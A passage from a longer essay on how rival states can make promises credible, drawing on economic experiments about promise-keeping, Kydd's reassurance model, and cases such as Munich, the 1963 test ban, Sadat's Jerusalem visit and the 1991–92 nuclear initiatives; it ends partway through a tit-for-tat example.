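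Farrell called this second case only "rather unclear". The reasoning is circular, since the promise is worth keeping if the listener believes it and worth believing if the speaker will keep it. It would be just as consistent if everybody ignored promises and nobody kept them. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language behave like that. People start from what the words ordinarily mean, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This doesn't help with an exploiter, which does better by defecting whatever it has said.

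### Testing Aumann's argument

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested both positions on 162 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. They played ten rounds in anonymous pairs, re-paired at random each round. One member of each pair sent the other a slip of paper marked with the move he or she intended to make, though some groups sent no messages and some senders had to choose their move before writing the message. The payoffs were those of two trustworthy types, in three versions that differed in how much a cooperator lost if the other player defected. The trust threshold was two thirds in the mildest version, as in the worked example, and seven eighths in the riskiest. Some groups played a prisoner's dilemma instead.

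| Condition | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|
| No messages | 35% |
| Message first, then move | 94% after a promise to cooperate |
| Move first, then message | 52% after a promise to cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 10% |

When senders sent their message before moving, 95 per cent promised to cooperate. Almost all of them kept the promise, and almost all of their partners believed it. The results barely changed in the riskier versions of the game. When the sender had already moved, and both players knew it, the results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 80 per cent of the time, but nearly everyone defected.

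Farrell's distinction thus seems to be real. But a listener in a negotiation, unlike the listener in Barcelona, usually does not know whether the speaker decided what to do before or after speaking. An assurance sounds the same whether a leader gives it while still making up his mind or to cover plans that his staff have already drawn up.

An earlier experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, which Charness describes, gives Aumann more support. Players announced their intentions simultaneously. They announced cooperation 81 per cent of the time but cooperated only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. Even when both had announced cooperation, players kept their word only half the time. In a comparison game where a defector earned the same whether or not the other player cooperated, they kept it 96 per cent of the time. The comparison game was also slightly less risky,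 but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. People apparently discount a promise when they can see that the speaker would profit from a false one.

### Promises that cost something to keep

In these games, a promiser who expected cooperation had no reason to cheat. A harder test is whether people keep a promise when breaking it would earn them more.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, ran such a test at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in fifteen sessions of 24 to 36 participants each. Player A can stay out, in which case both players get $5, or go in and depend on player B. B can then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gives A $12 unless it comes up 1. If A gets nothing, A cannot tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a 1. Each pair plays only once, so B has no future dealings with A to protect.

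In some sessions B could first write A a message of any kind. The share of Bs who rolled rose from 44 per cent without messages to 67 per cent with them. When staying out was worth $7 instead of $5, it rose from 25 to 49 per cent. The As also went in more often when they could receive a message. Letting A write to B instead made no significant difference, so the message had to come from the person who would face the temptation.

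Of the Bs who promised to roll, 79 per cent did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised but did not. This 46-point gap overstates the effect of promising, because someone who already means to roll is probably more willing to promise it. Comparing sessions with and without messages avoids this problem and gives an effect of 22 to 24 points. That is a large effect for messages that were free to send, though about a fifth of the promisers broke their word to gain $4.

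Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect to guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than they expect. Let τ be B's estimate of how likely A thinks it is that B will roll. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so a B who does not roll deprives A of an expected 10τ dollars. If B minds each dollar of that disappointment as much as losing γ dollars of his own, he rolls when

14 − 10γτ < 10, or γτ > 0.4

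A promise works by raising τ, B's estimate of how confident A is that he will roll. Suppose γ, B's sensitivity to guilt, is 0.5. If B thinks A is 60 per cent confident, cheating gains him $4 and the guilt feels like losing $3, so he cheats. If a promise raises his estimate to 90 per cent, the guilt feels like losing $4.50, so he rolls.

The Bs' guesses fit this account. In the $5 sessions with messages from B, Bs who rolled guessed on average that the As put the chance of a roll at 73 per cent, while those who did not roll guessed 45 per cent. But a B who has decided to roll may assume that the As expect it, so the choice could have led to the guess.

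Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations. In Jena, 192 students played eight rounds with the same choice, paid in euros. They first chatted in pairs, and most promised to roll if they were chosen to decide. The computer then randomly chose one of each pair to decide and moved half of the deciders to a new partner. Deciders knew whether they had been moved and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the partners did not know about the switch. A decider could therefore face somebody who was counting on a roll because of another person's promise.

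Deciders who had promised and stayed with the same partner rolled 73 per cent of the time. Those who had promised and then faced a partner holding someone else's promise rolled 54 per cent of the time, although they believed that the partner's expectations were about as high. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, the two rates should have been about the same. Whether the new partner had received any promise made almost no difference to how often deciders rolled. People seemed to feel bound by their own word to the particular person they had given it to.

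*Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) reports some evidence on the other side. When players could only send or withhold a ready-made promise, instead of writing their own messages, people behaved much as they had with no messages at all. If people kept promises only because they disliked breaking their word, a ready-made promise should have worked too. Perhaps neither player felt that sending a prepared sentence counted as giving one's word. A mere mark on a slip was enough in Barcelona, but there the sender would have lost by breaking a promise that the other player believed.

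The participants might also have behaved well because the experimenters were watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, which was meant to remove any concern about what an outsider would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

Experiments that use written messages may understate how much talking raises cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results from experiments in which each person gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. Communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. It was also stronger in larger groups.

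Meeting in person may help people cooperate mainly by letting them judge whom to trust, rather than through the promises they make. In an experiment by He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), reported in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute roughly 74 per cent of this increase, or about 41 points, to people recognising whether their partner was cooperative and acting accordingly. The remaining 15 points or so come from everything else, including promises and feeling less like strangers.

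### Oaths, handshakes and children's promises

People have long tried to strengthen a promise by making it more solemn. The ancient Greeks believed the gods would punish anyone who swore a false oath, according to *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*. Modern oaths, such as the one Dutch bankers take, mostly no longer carry that threat.

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in an online game, then declared their income for tax, and could keep more by lying. A control group took no oath. Ten oaths improved tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect. Forty-four researchers had proposed and chosen the oaths, and neither they nor laypeople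 predicted which would work best.

The most basic oath was a declaration that the person would provide honest information, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The other twenty put a longer statement before that declaration. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* reports that the most effective oath named the specific behaviour it ruled out. Aarhus University's *A promise is not just a promise* reports that oaths appealing to trust, empathy or a sense of community had little effect, though the university thinks appeals to trust might do more where people have stronger ties. The university also advises presenting an oath just before the act it covers, but the evidence for this is weak, since IESE Insight reports that timing had no significant effect.

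If the finding about content applies to diplomacy, a leader should ask for a promise to keep a specific army out of a specific territory rather than a general declaration of friendship. However, the participants were alone at a screen and made no promises to anyone they knew.

A handshake has even less content than an oath. Schroeder and colleagues (2019), in *Handshaking Promotes Deal-Making by Signaling Cooperative Intent*, reported that pairs who shook hands before negotiating reached better joint results, and that handshakes made negotiators less likely to lie. Journals have since retracted other papers by one of the co-authors, so the result should carry little weight until an independent team repeats it. The result also concerns handshakes before a negotiation, whereas rival leaders usually shake hands to close one. Almost everyone will shake hands when custom requires it, so Aumann's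 argument applies to handshakes too, and the other side probably learns more from a refusal.

Children seem to treat promises as binding from an early age. Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello (2017), in *Young Children Mostly Keep, and Expect Others to Keep, Their Promises*, studied three- and five-year-olds. Those who had promised to continue a cleaning task kept at it longer than those who had not. The children also protested when a partner broke a promise to share stickers. These results fit Vanberg's view that a promise creates an obligation of its own, though they do not show how much temptation that obligation can withstand.

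### Leaders face to face

If conversation helps mainly by letting people judge each other, leaders who meet in person should have an advantage over those who only exchange notes. Marcus Holmes argues that they do in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), drawing on neuroscience. People unconsciously mirror each other's expressions and movements, and he thinks this reveals intentions that a letter would not convey. Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) puts more weight on the relationship. Leaders who meet can form a bond, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did, and that bond may lead them to trust each other despite the hostility between their states.

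Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) make the more cautious claim in *The Personal Touch* that leaders treat their impressions of a counterpart as evidence of sincerity and base policy on them. Leaders can do this even when their impressions are wrong, as Chamberlain did when he believed he could trust Hitler, one of the paper's cases.

On 15 September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Berchtesgaden to discuss Hitler's claim to the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. A few days later he wrote to his sister that, despite the hardness and ruthlessness he had seen in Hitler's face, he had the impression of a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". When they met again a week after the first meeting, Hitler raised his demands. At the end of the month Chamberlain signed the Munich Agreement, which gave Hitler the Sudetenland. He also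 brought home a paper, signed by both men, saying that their two peoples wished never to go to war with one another again. German troops marched into Prague on 15 March 1939.

Chamberlain had noticed something accurate about Hitler and discounted it. He badly wanted peace, which gave him a motive to believe what he heard. One failure does not prove that personal impressions are worthless. Margaret Thatcher met Gorbachev in December 1984 and announced that she could do business with him, and she was right. People remember both judgments because of what happened afterwards, so a fair test would also have to count the forgotten ones.

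*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies of lie detection in general, in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying, without special aids or training. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

Suppose a leader thinks a counterpart is equally likely to be trustworthy or an exploiter, and then finds him sincere in person. If the leader is as good a judge as the average participant, the probability that the counterpart is trustworthy rises from 50 per cent to 0.61/(0.61 + 0.53), or just under 54 per cent. That is far below the two-thirds threshold from the worked example. A leader who was already 64 per cent sure would reach 67 per cent and just cross it. Such an impression should therefore change the decision only for a leader who was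 already close to the threshold.

The students in the study by He and colleagues evidently did better than that. They were judging whether a partner was generally cooperative, which may be easier than judging whether a particular statement is a lie, and their partners had not spent a career learning to hide their intentions. A leader's accuracy is probably closer to the lie-detection figure when the counterpart has prepared a deception, and higher when neither side is trying to deceive.

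Personal impressions may also affect how much checking a leader demands. Alecsandru (2020), in *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that states need some trust before they can agree on verification, although the usual view is that they need less verification the more they trust each other. Inspections reveal military secrets to the inspecting side, and a government's view of its rival's trustworthiness affects how much it will reveal and how much ambiguity it will accept. One of her cases is the 2002 Moscow Treaty, in which the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their deployed nuclear warheads. George W. Bush had met Vladimir Putin the year before and said he had got a sense of his soul. The treaty contained no verification provisions of its own, but inspections under an earlier treaty, START I, were still running, so Bush was not relying on his impression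 alone.

Talk can also help rivals without settling whether either is honest. In *Diplomacy's Value*, Rathbun (2014) disputes the common scholarly view that negotiators have no reason to reveal private information or believe what others say. In 1925 Germany was disarmed and partly occupied, and had almost nothing to bargain with. Its foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, proposed that France and Germany renounce force over their common border and that Britain aid whichever was attacked. This led to the Treaty of Locarno. Rathbun credits the treaty to negotiators who exchanged honest information and concessions, and so found terms that suited all three governments. He grants that no style of diplomacy can produce an agreement unless some outcome suits both sides better than the status quo.

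In Farrell and Rabin's analysis, a speaker whose interests partly coincide with the listener's has reason to tell the truth about some things, such as which concession he values most, even if the listener should still doubt his promises. Stresemann favoured conciliation because Germany was weak and had to come to terms with its former enemies. That reason held while Germany remained weak. In March 1936 Germany, now rearming under Hitler, broke the Locarno treaty by sending troops into the Rhineland.

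### From students to heads of state

The experiments with anonymous partners and single encounters deliberately exclude reputation, retaliation and future dealings, so they measure the effect of the promise alone. In the trust games, that effect was about 20 percentage points. Leaders presumably learned as children, like everyone else, to keep promises, so it would be surprising if their word had no force at all. But political careers may favour people with fewer scruples or more practice at deceiving.

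The size of the temptation is a more serious difference. In the worked example, an exploiter gains 2 by cheating a cooperator, so if his discomfort at breaking a promise outweighs that gain, he will behave like a trustworthy type. If the payoffs are multiplied by ten, he gains 20 from cheating, and the same discomfort no longer stops him. If guilt grows with the harm he does, as in Charness and Dufwenberg's model, it may still be enough to stop him. The experiments had only a few dollars at stake, so they cannot show which is true of a leader who might gain a province.

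A leader also acts for other people. A student who keeps a promise bears any loss himself, but a prime minister who keeps one when it harms his country may feel that he is risking other people's security to satisfy his own conscience. His successor faces a government that is relying on somebody else's word, which is roughly the position of the deciders whom Vanberg moved to a new partner. Those deciders understood what their new partners expected, but it barely affected what they did.

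Even if leaders kept their promises as often as the students in Santa Barbara, that would be enough only for some purposes. A 79 per cent chance of cooperation is above the two-thirds threshold in the worked example, but below the seven eighths required in Charness's riskiest game, and far below what a state would need if a broken promise meant having its air force destroyed on the ground.

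## Costly first moves and restraint answered in kind

A party whose promise fails to convince the other side can act first and be judged by what it does. This is usually called reassurance. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) describes it as an attempt by states to signal that their goals are compatible so that they can avoid conflict. In a 2000 article and then in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when reassurance should succeed.

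Backing a promise with a fixed sacrifice, such as publicly destroying something valuable, does not help show that a party is trustworthy. Suppose the sacrifice would persuade the other side to cooperate, and that both sides would otherwise defect. In the worked example, a trustworthy party would then give up at most R − P = 2 to be trusted, while an exploiter would give up as much as T − P = 4. The exploiter would therefore accept any sacrifice that the trustworthy party would accept, and only the exploiter would accept a sacrifice of 3.

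The first move has to require an exploiter to give up more than a trustworthy party would, and passing up a chance to cheat meets that condition. Both types lose the same amount if they cooperate and the other side cheats. But if the other side cooperates, only the exploiter could have done better by cheating.

### Splitting the stake in two

In Kydd's model, two parties play the same game twice, and the first round may matter more or less than the second. In the simplified version here, which uses the numbers from the worked example, the parties first play for a share *a* of the stake, see what each other did, and then play for the remaining 1 − *a*. A trustworthy party cooperates in the second round only if both cooperated in the first.

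An exploiter that knows its partner to be trustworthy has two plans to choose from:

- cheat at once, which pays *a*T + (1 − *a*)P
- cooperate first and cheat in the second step, which pays *a*R + (1 − *a*)T

Cheating at once is at least as good when

*a*/(1 − *a*) ≥ (T − P)/(T − R) = 4/2 = 2

The first step must therefore be at least twice as large as the second, so *a* must be at least two thirds. At exactly two thirds the exploiter is indifferent, and the example assumes it cheats at once.

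The trustworthy party can now work out what it risks. If its partner is trustworthy too, cooperation brings R in both steps. If its partner is an exploiter, it gets S in the first step but protects itself in the second. If it defects in the first step, a trustworthy partner will take it for an exploiter and defect in the second. With *p* again standing for the probability that the partner is trustworthy, cooperating first is the better choice when

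*p*[*a*(R − T) + (1 − *a*)(R − P)] ≥ (1 − *p*)*a*(P − S)

With *a* at two thirds, this becomes (4/3)*p* ≥ (4/3)(1 − *p*), so the trust threshold is one half, down from two thirds when the parties staked everything at once. It falls partly because an exploiter can now take only part of the stake, and partly because a party that defects first loses the chance of later cooperation.

| Share played first | Exploiter cheats at once | Exploiter cooperates, then cheats | Trust that a trustworthy party needs |
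|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 5.5 | 67% |
| Two thirds | 4.67 | 4.67 | 50% |
| Three quarters | 5 | 4.5 | 55% |
| All of it | 6 | 4 | 67% |

When only a quarter of the stake comes first, the exploiter does much better by behaving well and waiting. The trustworthy party then learns nothing from this good behaviour and still needs the same two-thirds probability to take the second step. Exploiters can easily imitate small gestures. A government that frees a prisoner or sends a sports team abroad gives up almost nothing it would need for an attack.

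An exploiter that is unsure whether its partner is also an exploiter reveals itself sooner, because waiting gains it nothing if the partner is one. If it thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, a first step of one half is enough to make it cheat at once.

The example depends on several conditions that real rivals may not meet. The stake must be divisible, each side must see correctly what the other did, and a loss in the first step must not leave a party too weak to defend itself in the second. There must be no third step that an exploiter could wait for, and both sides must know the payoffs and calculate well. Kydd, in *International Relations Theory*, admits that the assumption of rational states is false as a description, though he thinks it may be close enough in some contexts.

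### How far the theory holds

According to *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), Kydd shows that two trustworthy states can always find a first step of the right size, however little they trust each other. The less they trust each other, the smaller that step should be. Offensive realists, who believe that states must assume the worst about one another, deny that a right size exists. They argue that a frightened state will not dare to take a step large enough to be convincing, and that hostile states will readily copy one small enough to be safe.

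Kydd's conclusion holds only for some payoffs. In Yoder and Haynes's version, being trusted is worth the same to both types. In the worked example, it is worth twice as much to the exploiter as to the trustworthy type. If each side then thinks the chance that the other is trustworthy is below one third, no split of the stake separates the types, because any first step the trustworthy type would risk is too small to make the exploiter reveal itself.

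Yoder and Haynes also tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. A computer paired players at random and gave each one the payoffs of either a trustworthy type or an exploiter. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. They played two rounds, and the first was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second.

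The results moved in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first-round stakes were lowest, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. When the stakes were highest, trustworthy players made nearly 85 per cent of those moves, but few players risked cooperating. Pairs of trustworthy players reached cooperation in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

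However, players cooperated much less than predicted. When players began with a one-third chance that their partner was trustworthy, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and the players could lose only a little money. Governments with more to lose would probably be even more cautious.

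### Osgood's GRIT

Decades before Kydd's model, the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a practical procedure for the Cold War, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. He set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). It works as follows:

1. A government announces that it will take a series of steps to reduce tension, as a deliberate policy.
2. It makes each step public before carrying it out, and invites the rival to answer in some form.
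3. It carries out the step. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country, but large and plain enough to convince the rival that something has changed.
4. If the rival answers with a comparable step, the government takes a larger one.
5. If the rival does not answer, the government continues for a considerable time anyway, even if tension rises elsewhere. It can reverse its steps later without great loss.

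GRIT requires more patience than tit for tat, in which a player copies the other side's last move. A survey experiment offers some support for this patience. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) found that Americans readily take another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but are sceptical of its cooperative ones. If officials react the same way, one friendly step is unlikely to outweigh a hostile one.

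Osgood's small first steps are a problem on Kydd's account because an exploiter can match them and wait for the larger ones. The promise to answer in kind adds to the problem. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which a state that reliably rewards cooperation gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate for now, so cooperation increases in the short term but is weaker evidence of who can be trusted.

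Some of Osgood's examples avoid this difficulty. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a report of a talk he gave, describes his suggestion that America's early-warning system should work in both directions, to show that the country did not intend to strike first. Only a government planning to strike first would lose much by this. He also suggested withdrawing from some foreign bases. Even a peaceful state would lose something by doing so, but an aggressive one would lose more if it needed the bases for an attack.

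### Kennedy and the test ban, 1963

Kennedy took the best-known step of this kind on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University in Washington, he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. According to Bunn, Kennedy knew Osgood's book.

The United States gave up little by halting atmospheric tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), considered the halt mainly a psychological gesture, since the Americans had recently finished a large series of tests and still had plenty of data to analyse. They could still test underground, and could resume atmospheric testing if the Soviet Union did.

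Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and within a week Khrushchev welcomed it and announced that he was halting production of strategic bombers. Etzioni suspected that the bombers were due to be phased out anyway. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It took effect on 10 October (Common Dreams, 2013).

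Informal steps continued after the treaty. The Belfer Center article lists matching cuts in defence budgets, production of nuclear material for weapons, and front-line troops in Central Europe. Officials consulted informally before each announcement, according to Russia Matters, but they did not negotiate the details or verify the cuts. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

Kennedy's halt probably did not produce the treaty. According to a history from the Hoover Institution, the American pursuit of a test ban began with Eisenhower in 1958, and Kennedy had decided by April 1961 to continue it. Time's *Foreign Relations* reports that Kennedy announced test-ban talks in Moscow that July in the same speech as the halt, so the Soviet government must have agreed to the talks before it heard of the halt. An essay in The New York Review of Books gives two other causes of the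 treaty, the shock of the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to reduce the cost of the arms race.

In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Threats of War, Chances for Peace*, Kennedy said that even the most hostile nations would keep treaty obligations that were in their own interest, and only those. He was not asking his audience to trust the Soviet Union's good nature. A ban on atmospheric tests suited this view because other countries could detect violations from outside Soviet territory. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

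The thaw also looks one-sided in data cited in *Social theory and the de-escalation of international conflict* (Kriesberg, 1984). Researchers had rated governments' actions towards one another as cooperative or conflicting. In 1963 and 1964, American actions towards the Soviet Union were cooperative on balance, but Soviet actions towards the United States were not. Yearly totals can hide a cooperative summer, so the data do not rule out a real Soviet response to the speech, but they suggest it was narrower than the episode's American admirers tend to assume.

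### Sadat in Jerusalem, 1977

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, took a much riskier step. On 9 November 1977 he told his parliament that he was ready to go even to the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to seek peace. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, invited him, and on 19 November Sadat landed in Israel, which no Arab state then recognised. He addressed the Knesset the next day. Its speaker was Yitzhak Shamir, who later asked King Hussein for his word.

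By going to Jerusalem, Sadat gave up the Arab refusal to deal openly with Israel, and he could hardly take that back after doing it in front of the world. He made no concession on terms, and demanded that Israel leave all the land it had occupied in 1967 and accept a Palestinian state. His foreign minister resigned before the trip, and within weeks of it several Arab governments had frozen relations with Egypt. In 1979, after the peace treaty, the Arab League suspended Egypt's membership. Egyptian Islamists assassinated Sadat in October 1981, and the peace was among their grievances.

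These losses would have hurt Egypt more if it had been planning another war, because it would have needed money from the Gulf and the help of Syria, its partner in the attack of 1973. A president who intended to live at peace with Israel could manage without Syria and hope that American aid would replace the Gulf money. The visit therefore comes close to what Kydd's theory requires. Sadat's physical courage also impressed many Israelis, but he would have needed it just as much if the visit had been a deception.

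Some Israelis suspected a deception. Shortly before the visit, the chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, publicly warned that Sadat might be preparing another surprise like that of 1973. Begin went ahead with the visit and returned it at Ismailia in Egypt on 25 December. The talks went badly, and it took nearly another year and strong American pressure to reach the Camp David Accords of September 1978. The two states signed a peace treaty on 26 March 1979.

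The treaty was carried out in stages, so neither side had to trust the other with everything at once. Israel handed back about two thirds of the Sinai peninsula by January 1980, the two countries exchanged ambassadors the next month, and Israel left almost all the rest in April 1982. (The two-step example uses the same first share by coincidence.) Egypt also accepted limits on its forces in the Sinai, which would have made a surprise attack harder even for a successor with worse intentions.

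### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991–92

Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin used unilateral steps on a far larger scale in the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The initiatives mainly concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield and which no treaty limited. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act on its own and challenge the Soviet Union to do something comparable.

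On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Gorbachev responded on 5 October, promising to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and tactical missile warheads, remove tactical weapons from ships, and suspend nuclear tests for a year. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The next day Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed that Russia would honour Soviet arms-control obligations and added pledges of his own.

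Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals up to that time. He reports these totals from Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton:

| Tactical nuclear weapons | 1991 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 |

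Estimates of the Soviet arsenal in 1991 differ by as much as 6,700 weapons, more than the whole American reduction of about 5,500. The initiatives included no inspections or data exchanges, so outsiders could not tell how many weapons the Soviet Union had started with, let alone how many Russia had destroyed. Even the American figures were confusing. Handler found that the United States had pledged to eliminate its entire stock of 850 warheads of one type, but official documents later listed 1,170 as dismantled.

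At a conference in 2000, Russia said that it had "fully and consistently implemented" its pledges on tactical weapons. But in 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2018 listed the initiatives among the commitments that Russia was violating. Because there were no inspections, the United States could not easily show the public that Russia had broken its pledges, and Russia would have had trouble proving its innocence even if it had kept them.

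The steps were also smaller sacrifices than they seem from the number of weapons involved, and a state reveals little about its intentions by giving up weapons it no longer wants. America's Joint Staff had already recommended eliminating the artillery shells, which it thought troublesome, expensive and largely obsolete, although civilian officials at the Pentagon objected. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin had pledged to dismantle would have become obsolete and been retired anyway.

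Bush was worried instead about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, which had been unclear to the United States during the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. Both governments wanted the tactical weapons gathered in safer places before the Soviet Union broke apart, and Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev a reason to do it. Corin notes that the Soviet military had already moved such weapons out of most of the republics, but the initiatives probably made the rest of the withdrawal faster and politically easier. They needed no ratification and were under way within weeks, whereas a treaty might not have been finished before the Soviet Union broke apart.

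### Whether first moves build trust

In all three cases the leaders had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the first move. Khrushchev needed relief from the arms race. Sadat had a weak economy and wanted American help. His envoy had also met Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, secretly in Morocco two months before the visit. Moscow and Washington both feared losing track of nuclear weapons. A sceptic can reasonably say that interests changed first and that the gestures only made the change public.

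In Kydd's theory, though, a government becomes trustworthy when its interests or values change, and the gesture only lets a rival find out. The objection therefore succeeds only where the rival already knew, or would soon have found out without the gesture. It is strong against the 1963 case, because the talks were already arranged, and against the initiatives of 1991, because the danger was obvious to both sides. It is weaker against Sadat's visit, because a week earlier Israel's chief of staff still thought Egypt might be planning to attack.

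Sadat had tried a less risky approach in early 1971, when, as Kriesberg recounts, he offered to start reopening the Suez Canal if Israel withdrew from part of the Sinai. Dayan had proposed something similar a few months earlier, but no agreement followed, and Egypt went to war in 1973. The comparison favours the riskier move, but the war changed what both countries wanted, so the visit may not fully explain the different result.

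Two of Gorbachev's unilateral moves drew different responses from the United States. In August 1985 he stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same, much as Kennedy had done. The Reagan administration dismissed the halt as propaganda and went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Those tanks were among the forces the Soviet Union would have needed to invade the West. Bush answered in May 1989 with a proposal to reduce both alliances' forces in Europe, and a treaty followed in November 1990.

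Kydd uses Gorbachev's policy as his main example of reassurance by costly signals. Others have described it as GRIT, including the political scientist Alan Collins, who defends that reading against a critic in *Reply*. Much else had changed between 1985 and 1988, including the signing of a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, so American officials were readier to believe Gorbachev. Still, the two steps differed in the way that should matter under the theory. A Soviet government bent on war could have stopped testing for eighteen months and lost little, but it would have wanted to keep the tanks.

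## Repetition, retaliation, reputation and collateral

A well-chosen first move can show that a government is trustworthy, but rivals also have to deal with governments that aren't. An untrustworthy government may still keep a promise if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Since no court will impose that loss, the parties have to impose it themselves.

### Retaliation and the next round

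Suppose two exploiters with the payoffs of the worked example meet in round after round, and each threatens to defect for ever once the other has cheated. Let d be the weight each gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that a payoff of 4 in the next round is worth 4d now, and one in the round after that 4d². An exploiter that always keeps its promise gets

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

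If it cheats, it gets T once and P in every later round:

T + dP/(1 − d)

Keeping the promise is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2

The exploiter therefore keeps its word if it values the next round at least half as much as this one. It gains 2 now by cheating but loses 2 in every later round, and at d = 1/2 those losses are worth exactly 2 today. This condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because defecting is still the best reply if each side expects the other to defect in every round.

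The weight d depends on patience and on the chance of a next round. Suppose a president values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's, has an even chance of losing the coming election, and does not care what happens after leaving office. His d is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so he cheats. A king who is equally patient and has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the year has a d of about 0.86 and keeps his promise. If he learns of a plot to overthrow him, his d falls. When both sides know which round will be the last, nothing deters cheating in that round. Neither side then has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

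The threat of retaliation fails if a decisive surprise attack would leave the victim unable to hit back. If the attacker could then expect 4 in every later round instead of 2, cheating pays at any d below 1. Slow detection also favours the cheater. If the other side takes two rounds to notice, the cheater collects T twice, and d has to be at least 0.71 to deter cheating.

Permanent retaliation has two further weaknesses. It hurts the victim as much as the cheater, since both get 2 instead of 4, so a cheater may reasonably hope that the victim will relent. And because it is permanent, one false report could end cooperation for good.

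### Tit for tat and the misread act

Tit for tat is less drastic. It starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. It came first in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, in which every strategy played every other for total points (University of Helsinki lecture notes, 2011). A cheater facing tit for tat can make amends by cooperating for one round while the other side retaliates. Cheating once and then making amends gains the cheater T − R = 2 in one round and loses it R − S = 4 in the next, so with these payoffs tit for tat also deters an exploiter whose d is at least one half. *The evolution of cooperation* (2022), a set of notes on Axelrod's book of that name, quotes his warning that a player unlikely to meet the other again does better by defecting right away.

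Tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. Suppose both sides play it, and in the first round one party takes the other's cooperation for a defection:

| Round | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates, but the first party sees a defection |
| 2 | Defects in reprisal | Cooperates |
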